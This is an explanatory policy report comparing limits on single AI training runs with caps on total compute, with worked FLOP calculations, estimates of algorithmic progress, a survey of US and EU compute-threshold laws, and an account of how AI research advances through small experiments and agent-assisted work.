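# Limits on single AI training runs versus limits on total compute: how each would constrain AI research

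## What are the two kinds of limit, and what are they meant to slow?

Compute limits are rules that restrict how much computation people may use to build artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the computation itself and, loosely, the chips that supply it. Proposals take two main forms. A per-run limit forbids or regulates any single training run above a stated size. An aggregate limit caps the total compute that one company or country controls, measured either as a stock of chips or as an amount of computation over a period. Both aim to slow the development of more capable AI. They differ most in their effect on research into better methods. People, and increasingly AI systems, do this research through many experiments, most of them much smaller than the training run behind a released model.

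### Training runs, experiments and FLOP

A training run produces an AI model by passing data through a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, and adjusting them to improve the model's outputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A limit in FLOP therefore restricts speed multiplied by time, while a limit on chips restricts only speed and lets the total grow for as long as the chips keep running.

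*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides developers' compute into training compute, experimental compute for trying out ideas, and inference compute for running finished models. It cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. "Experiments" here covers any training that did not directly shape a public product, so some of those runs may have been large.

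Regulators target compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone who has them can copy, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and that sellers or governments can withhold. A handful of firms dominate key steps of chip production. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large-scale AI work is also detectable, because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. They still call compute a crude proxy for risk, useful mainly as a first filter.

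### Algorithmic progress

The same number of FLOP produces a better model each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is a little misleading because it also covers better training data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate. Based on more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023, it found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three. The compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), so better methods have contributed nearly as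 much to progress as bigger runs.

More recent estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the range as 3 to 60 times a year. The top figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to frontier AI development and where Barnett also works. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the analysis tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. A weighted average of the trends gives about 60 times a year, and the median gives 16. The trends for single levels run from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which suggests that a few models can change the result substantially. In the discussion under the analysis, a critic argued that the figure of 60 was due to two inefficient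 models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author dropped both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded the point but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. The author's own forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The figure of 60 measures how quickly cheaper models catch up to a level that another model has already reached. Developers often achieve this by training on the larger model's output. If a limit stopped large runs everywhere, there would be no new leading models to learn from, and this kind of progress would presumably slow once developers had learned what they could from the old ones.

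Other work points to lower numbers. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains are much smaller in small runs than in large ones. If so, a rule that limits the size of runs also slows some of the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken the rule. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

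This spread makes a very large difference to a per-run limit. Suppose a government fixes the limit at 10^24 FLOP for two years. By the end, a run at the limit would match what 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have achieved at the start if progress is threefold a year, 10^26 if it is tenfold, and 3.6 × 10^27 if it is sixtyfold. A regulator can lower the limit to compensate, but needs to know roughly how fast to lower it.

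### The feedback loop

AI systems may eventually find most of the better methods. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how their improvements could lead to further improvements without any new chips. Suppose a company trains a model that can do the work of an AI researcher. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can afterwards run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025. The copies devise and test changes to training methods, data and model design. A successful change might halve the compute each copy needs, so the company can run twice as many on the same chips, or it might make training more efficient, so the company can train a more capable successor. The larger or more capable workforce then looks for the next improvement.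 If progress keeps speeding up, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion.

But ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. Economists compare the two forces with a number, often written *r*, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than enough extra efficiency to supply the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, it yields too little, and the loop gradually dies out.

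Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates *r* at 1.07, close to the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI systems must take over new kinds of research task quickly enough that the tasks left to humans do not delay the rest. Both conditions held in 49% of simulated draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, which could stop the loop even where both conditions hold.

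Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a somewhat less dramatic result. In their calibration, the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain in model capability, on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising.

The loop uses compute to run the copies, test their ideas and train the successor. A per-run limit affects only runs large enough to exceed it, which may mean only the successor's training run. An aggregate limit affects all three uses. But a software-driven explosion by definition needs no growth in compute, so an aggregate limit that only froze a company's chips at their present number would leave the loop enough compute to produce one, provided *r* is above 1. To slow the loop, the limit has to reduce compute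 enough to make copies or experiments scarce, and researchers dispute how much this would slow it.

The timing of a limit also matters because, as Barnett notes, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Once a model capable of AI research exists, a cap on chips can limit the number of copies, but it would have to be extremely tight to prevent anyone from running the model at all.

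### Four quantities a rule could cap

The simplest limit caps the FLOP used in each run, but not the number of runs a developer does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the upper threshold. The draft agreement also restricts research into algorithms, because they would otherwise keep improving below the threshold. Existing laws mostly use FLOP per run as well, but their thresholds are higher and usually trigger duties rather than a ban.

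A rule could instead cap the total FLOP a developer uses in a given period, such as a month or a year. The developer could use the whole allowance on one large run or divide it among thousands of small ones, and every experiment would count toward the cap.

A rule could also cap the chips an actor holds. Since chips differ in speed, proposals usually count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total computing speed. Otherwise an owner could stay within the cap and still gain compute by swapping old chips for faster ones. Scher and colleagues combine their per-run limit with a rule that nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. This rule limits what people can do unobserved, but not how many chips they can hold in total. A looser kind of aggregate limit slows the growth of compute. In Plan A, a scenario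 that Rodriguez and Cox summarise in notes to a podcast, nations use compute cap-and-trade to hold growth to one doubling a year.

The last candidate is the share of compute that goes to research and development, which an R&D allocation cap would restrict. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides all compute between customer services, capability research and safety research, and an allocation cap would limit the share for capability research. Because the limit is relative to total compute, which doubles every six months in the model, research compute could also double every six months while its share stayed constant.

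### A developer with 100,000 chips

Take a developer that holds 100,000 H100s. Assume that each chip has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and averages 40% of it in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Both are round numbers. The cluster then delivers

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, which gives roughly 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

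This is a substantial developer, but not one of the largest. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 would cost around $3 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Under a per-run limit of 10^24 FLOP, the developer could still use all of its yearly compute, but could not concentrate it in one large run. A run of the maximum size would take the whole cluster just under seven hours, so the developer could do more than 1,200 a year, or three to four a day. Runs of 10^22 FLOP, the level below which Scher and colleagues would not require approval, would take about four minutes each. Without the limit, a single three-month run could use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some 300 times the permitted size.

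The other three caps affect the same developer differently. Their levels in this table are arbitrary, and for simplicity, all compute goes to research unless the cap requires otherwise.

| Quantity capped | Level | Research compute left per year | Runs of 10^24 FLOP that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per run | 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | about 1,260 |
| FLOP per year | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 100 |
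| Chips held | 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 126 |
| R&D share | 10% | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 126 |

The chip cap and the R&D cap allow the same amount of research in this example, but under the R&D cap the developer can keep using the other 90,000 chips to serve customers. Under any one of the three aggregate caps alone, the developer could use its whole allowance for a single run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the per-run limit.

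The same calculation for 16 H100s gives 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take the owner five years. A run of 10^22 would take about 18 days, so the owner could do about 20 a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take around one week on 16 H100s, which implies that each chip sustains about 10^15 FLOP/s, two and a half times the speed assumed here. At that speed, the owner could do about 50 a year. At the slower speed, the large developer does as much computation in less than an hour and a half as the small owner does in a year.

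## What do existing laws count?

Most laws that set a compute threshold apply it to a single model and the compute that went into training it. A developer that crosses the threshold has to report, test or publish something, and may then carry on. None of the laws described here forbids a run because of its size or limits how many runs a company does. Proposed bans start much lower. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, for example, sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Two US federal rules, both of which ended in 2025, came closer to counting total compute. One made owners of very large clusters report them, and the other rationed chip exports by country and company.

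| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of a model | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | In force |
| California SB 53 | Training compute of a model; company revenue | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million a year | Published safety framework, model and incident reports | In force |
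| New York RAISE Act | Training compute of a model; company revenue | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million a year | Similar duties, plus registration | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute of a model | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Speed of a computing cluster | 10^20 FLOP/s | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
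| US AI Diffusion Framework | Chips exported to a country or company | About 50,000 H100s per country over three years, with exceptions | Refusal of further export licences | Rescinded May 2025 |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has the lowest thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, puts the Act's lower threshold at 10^23 FLOP, where a developer must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. These duties have applied since August 2025.

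Developers can contest the presumption. The legal test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluations can show or the Commission can decide. The Commission can therefore designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a regulator with few staff a definite cutoff.

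The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power applies to the supply of a particular model in Europe and does not limit how much compute the developer can use for its next one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year,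 it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies, enough to buy 32 H100s at the price cited earlier.

One of the heavier duties affects AI systems that do AI research. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Using a model to develop better training methods would count as internal use. But the statute defines catastrophic risk by specific harms, such as help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. A rapid gain in research speed is not one of them, and the duty does not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

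New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The closest these state laws come to a prohibition is its rule that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the rule is a registration requirement and doesn't let the state refuse a run for being too large. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce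 RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened in November.

The version signed in 2025 instead defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. This test at least added up spending across runs, but it left out experiments on smaller models. Lawmakers replaced it with the revenue test before it took effect.

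Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. Unlike California and New York, it requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on transparency, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. California may go further. In November 2026 it released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

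### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls it the first working example of a compute threshold. Companies planning or carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations had to report it to the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share safety test results.

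The order also required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by fast networking. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, this threshold equals 100,000 chips, as many as the example developer in the previous section has. Running at 40% of its top speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to do 10^26 FLOP.

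Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold of this kind applies to the mere possession of computing infrastructure, whether the owner uses it to train models or to serve customers. It would have covered a cluster used only for small experiments. But it applied to each site separately, so a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two unconnected data centres would have owned more than 100,000 chips without having a cluster to report.

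President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Since then, federal policy has set no general compute threshold for model developers. According to CSIS, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. But on June 12, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls applied to these two existing models and included no rule about how much compute they had used.

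### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, just before leaving office. The Commerce Department, which wrote it, already restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The framework extended these controls worldwide and set quotas. It counted chips by their "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed that officials could convert into a number of H100s.

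The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, received an allocation of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement on security with Washington.

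Companies could obtain chips outside the country's allocation in several ways:

- A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using up any of the allocation.
- A company with approval for a particular country could build up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027.
- A cloud company based in the US or an allied country could get a general approval. It then had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the US and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. A US company also had to keep at least half of its compute at home.

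The export quotas were an aggregate limit in that they counted hardware regardless of how the owner used it. They would still have allowed large runs, since a country with 50,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The quotas counted only new exports, so chips already in a country did not count toward them.

The framework placed no cap on the chips that developers in the US, where most of the leading ones are, could buy and use at home. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes its purpose as keeping the lead in AI with the US and its allies. The framework is therefore a precedent for counting and allocating chips, but not for slowing research at the leading companies. It also had a per-run threshold, with export controls on the parameters of "controlled models", which were closed models trained with more than 10^26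 FLOP.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rules were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it. It promised a replacement and meanwhile turned to individual deals and licences. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A rule of January 2026 made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, but capped sales at half the volume sold to customers in the United States. This cap is a kind of quota, although it rises with American purchases and covers a limited class of chips.

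### Why regulators chose training compute

Apart from these export rules, regulators have counted the compute used to train a single model. They wanted a way to pick out models for scrutiny, and training compute suits that purpose because developers can estimate it in advance and because more of it generally produces a more capable model. Researchers have measured this relationship in scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction errors to its training compute, data and parameters. Individual abilities improve less regularly. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, could hardly do arithmetic, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

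Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets. They argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, since a developer who uses less compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker and less dangerous model. They do not count better algorithms as circumvention, because these lower the compute needed only gradually. This is reasonable for a threshold that triggers safety tests, which regulators can revise every year or two. It is much less reassuring for a limit meant to slow AI systems that improve algorithms, because a developer under such a limit would be looking for those improvements and might find them quickly.

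The laws allow for revision. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms make smaller runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But if models just above the threshold turn out to be harmless, or if ordinary companies can afford to train them, a regulator may want to raise it.

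### How many models will cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning estimated the number of models that fixed thresholds will cover by the end of 2028. They projected the world's total AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their central case. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when larger models used most of it.

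The median forecast is 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148. The number of new models above each threshold also grows every year. A threshold that stayed at one tenth of the largest training run so far would be more manageable, with a median forecast of a steady 14 to 16 models a year. These forecasts count models worldwide. The number under any one law could be lower, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe, or higher, if companies that modify a model also have duties.

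Even current counts of large models are uncertain. Kumar and Manning cite about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, two of them above 10^26. CSIS, also using Epoch AI's data, gives only about 18 above 10^25 for May 2026, including three above 10^26. A model's training compute does not shrink after release, so the two counts must have included different models. The three largest in the later count, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all date from 2025, which suggests that outsiders had no good estimates for newer models.

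The forecast also suggests how much compute these thresholds miss. Kumar and Manning assume that 60 to 70% of AI compute goes to things other than training released models, including experiments and serving users. Most experiments are far too small to cross a threshold, although in principle some could. A fixed threshold may therefore burden regulators with more and more models while the research that makes smaller models more capable continues below it.

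### Regulating the company instead

Some researchers would attach duties to the company that develops AI instead of to each model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what people can do with a model depends less and less on its training, because users can give it more compute when it answers, or connect it to tools and to other copies. They cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that performed as well as larger reasoning models after researchers had it generate and combine many attempts at an answer. Rules for the company could require a review whenever it finds such a method, even without new training. Stricter versions would require companies to register or obtain a licence.

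The example developer with 100,000 H100s could use all its compute on about 12 runs a year just below 10^26 FLOP, or more than 120 just below 10^25, without any run crossing the threshold in question. If each run trained a separate model, California's law would not make it a frontier developer, however much it learned from the runs. A rule based on the company's total research compute would cover it from the start.

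Defenders reply that model thresholds spare small actors. Large runs are expensive, so a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP exempts nearly all universities, start-ups and individual researchers, and they can know this before they begin. Licensing companies could instead protect the incumbents that can most easily afford a licence. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that company rules can turn into box-ticking and work poorly where many separate groups develop open models. They recommend company rules as a complement to rules for models.

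A company rule can have a size threshold too, which weakens the point about small actors, but it is hard to choose what to measure. Revenue is a poor guide to research capacity, because a laboratory with billions from investors and no product has little revenue, while a supermarket chain has a lot. California and New York avoid regulating supermarkets by applying the revenue test only to companies that have trained a frontier model, or begun to. The test therefore narrows the group with the heaviest duties and does not bring in companies that do all their research in smaller runs.

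A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would measure something closer to research effort. According to CSIS, it would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS suggests the yearly total may be meant to count the hundreds of experiments behind a cheap final run, such as the one that produced the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The bill would impose safety duties on these developers but would not cap their spending. It was not close to passing in mid-2026.

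## How does AI research advance without a single very large run?

Most improvements to AI methods start as changes to small models. A developer tests a change using little compute, repeats the test at larger sizes if the change helps, and adds it to a large model only near the end. By then the developer usually has a good idea of what the change will do.

### From an idea to a large model

Suppose a researcher thinks a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters would let it learn more from the same data. To test this, the researcher might first train two small models with 10^19 FLOP each, one using the old rule and one using the new. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), and a common choice is 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters. A single H100 running at 40% of its top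 speed could train each one in seven hours.

If the new rule gives better predictions, the researcher needs to know why. In an ablation, the researcher removes one component of the rule and trains the model again. If the result barely changes, the component was unnecessary. Ablations can also show that the gain came from something else, such as a setting the researcher changed along the way.

The researcher then repeats the comparison at, say, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Training both versions at all four sizes takes about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, nine-tenths of it for the largest pair. The example developer with 100,000 H100s has enough compute to do this in about nine minutes. The researcher fits a curve to the results to estimate how each version would perform in a much larger run. If the new rule still looks better, the developer may test it once more near full size and then combine it with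 other successful changes in the final run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a similar process. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

### Scaling laws

Small runs are informative because a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. The standard formula is

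L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of smaller runs. If they increase N and D in proportion, the loss depends roughly on compute, C, alone:

L = E + K/C^γ.

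Suppose γ is 0.15 and the new rule lowers K by 10%. Reaching a given loss then takes about half as much compute as before (0.9^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.50). The proportion saved is the same at every size, so even the smallest test shows it.

The rule might instead start with the same 10% advantage at 10^19 FLOP but have a γ of 0.14, so its loss would fall more slowly as compute grows. This table compares the two cases using invented numbers. The advantage is the percentage by which the new rule reduces the part of the loss above E.

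| Compute per run | Advantage if γ stays at 0.15 | Advantage if γ falls to 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 10% | 10% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 10% | 7.9% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 10% | 5.8% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10% | 3.6% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10% | 1.3% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10% | −1.0% |

A researcher who stopped at runs of 10^19 FLOP could not tell the two cases apart. By 10^22 FLOP, the difference is clear unless random variation between runs hides it. Extending the trend from there shows that the second rule will stop helping somewhere below 10^24 FLOP.

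Forecasts of this kind also work for abilities that users care about. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy on a benchmark, adjusted on multiple-choice tests for what a model would get by guessing. Using only runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points. Every run in the fit was below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement starts to require approval. The largest run they predicted used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of that agreement's upper limit.

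Developers have also extrapolated much further. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI forecast average performance on a programming test from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, according to Krajewski and colleagues.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A training run also needs good settings, the most important of which is the learning rate, which determines how far each step of training changes the parameters. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make training fail. Trying 20 learning rates at 10^24 FLOP would take 20 runs of that size. Trying them on a small stand-in model at 10^19 FLOP per run would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP in total, a five-thousandth of one large run.

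The best learning rate normally changes as a model gets wider (has more units in each layer). A technique called μ-parametrization largely prevents this. Developers rescale each layer's starting values and step sizes according to its width, so the best learning rate for a narrow model stays close to the best for a wide one. Krajewski and colleagues used this technique to choose their learning rate.

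A simpler rule set the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each adjustment. A batch of 64 worked well for 1.8 billion tokens, and the rule increased it in proportion to the square root of the amount of data. For 350 billion tokens, this gives a batch of about 890 without a search at that scale.

Comparisons between methods are also fairer when hyperparameters transfer well from small models to larger ones. Otherwise, a new method can look worse in a larger model only because its learning rate was tuned for a smaller one.

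### When small results mislead

Some abilities are hard to measure in small models. If a model gets almost every mathematics problem wrong, a better training method may not change its score. Krajewski and colleagues excluded from their fits any run that scored within five percentage points of guessing, because these results were too noisy. Their forecasts were also less accurate for some benchmarks than the overall average suggests, with an average error of 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

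Sudden jumps in ability make extrapolation even harder. Some result from the scoring, since a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can show no progress for a long time while the model gets more of each answer right. Others may be real changes that occur once loss falls below a certain level. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by tracking loss or the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, since both change more smoothly.

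In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as coding and science problems. An idea for better reinforcement learning therefore needs different tests, often on a model that can already succeed at some of the tasks.

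Small tests can also lead developers to reject good ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some of the most valuable methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. An idea that looks good at first and then fades wastes a few larger tests. But developers may drop an idea that helps only at large scale without ever learning that it works, so a per-run limit probably causes them to miss more ideas of this second kind.

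### How companies divide their compute

Companies rarely publish what they spend on experiments. The best-known figure is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, mentioned in the first section. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared it with the research spending that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

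| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are estimates with wide margins of error. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model family, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not.

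Besides small experiments, the remaining 77 to 90% includes synthetic data, models that the companies never released and, as Epoch AI notes for OpenAI, the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run. The figures also measure money rather than FLOP, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, while developers wait between runs or fix failed ones. If OpenAI's other work used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs' share of FLOP would be about 18%.

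OpenAI could have done a great deal of research under a strict per-run limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million on H100s operating at 40% of top speed, at $2 per H100-hour. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute other than final runs would have paid for about 3,200 such runs.

More recent figures suggest that research spending can grow while final runs shrink. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, even though OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion that year. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total includes the cost of serving customers and isn't broken down into experiments and final runs.

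Companies are starting to disclose more about how they use compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures that the company has begun to publish about itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest audited disclosures that could appear every two weeks. Their hypothetical example shows 64% of compute going to "capabilities R&D" and 19% to serving customers. Because "capabilities R&D" combines experiments with final training runs, a real disclosure in this form would not show the split between them.

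### What AI agents do in this work

AI agents now do a large share of the routine work in these experiments. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated over these months, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from better models.

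Agents' success also depends on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring matters for research that uses many small runs, since someone has to notice when one goes wrong.

In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median was just over $600 in mid-August, though EconoTimes notes that part of the recent growth may reflect a shift to more expensive models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This measures activity, some of which may have produced little of value.

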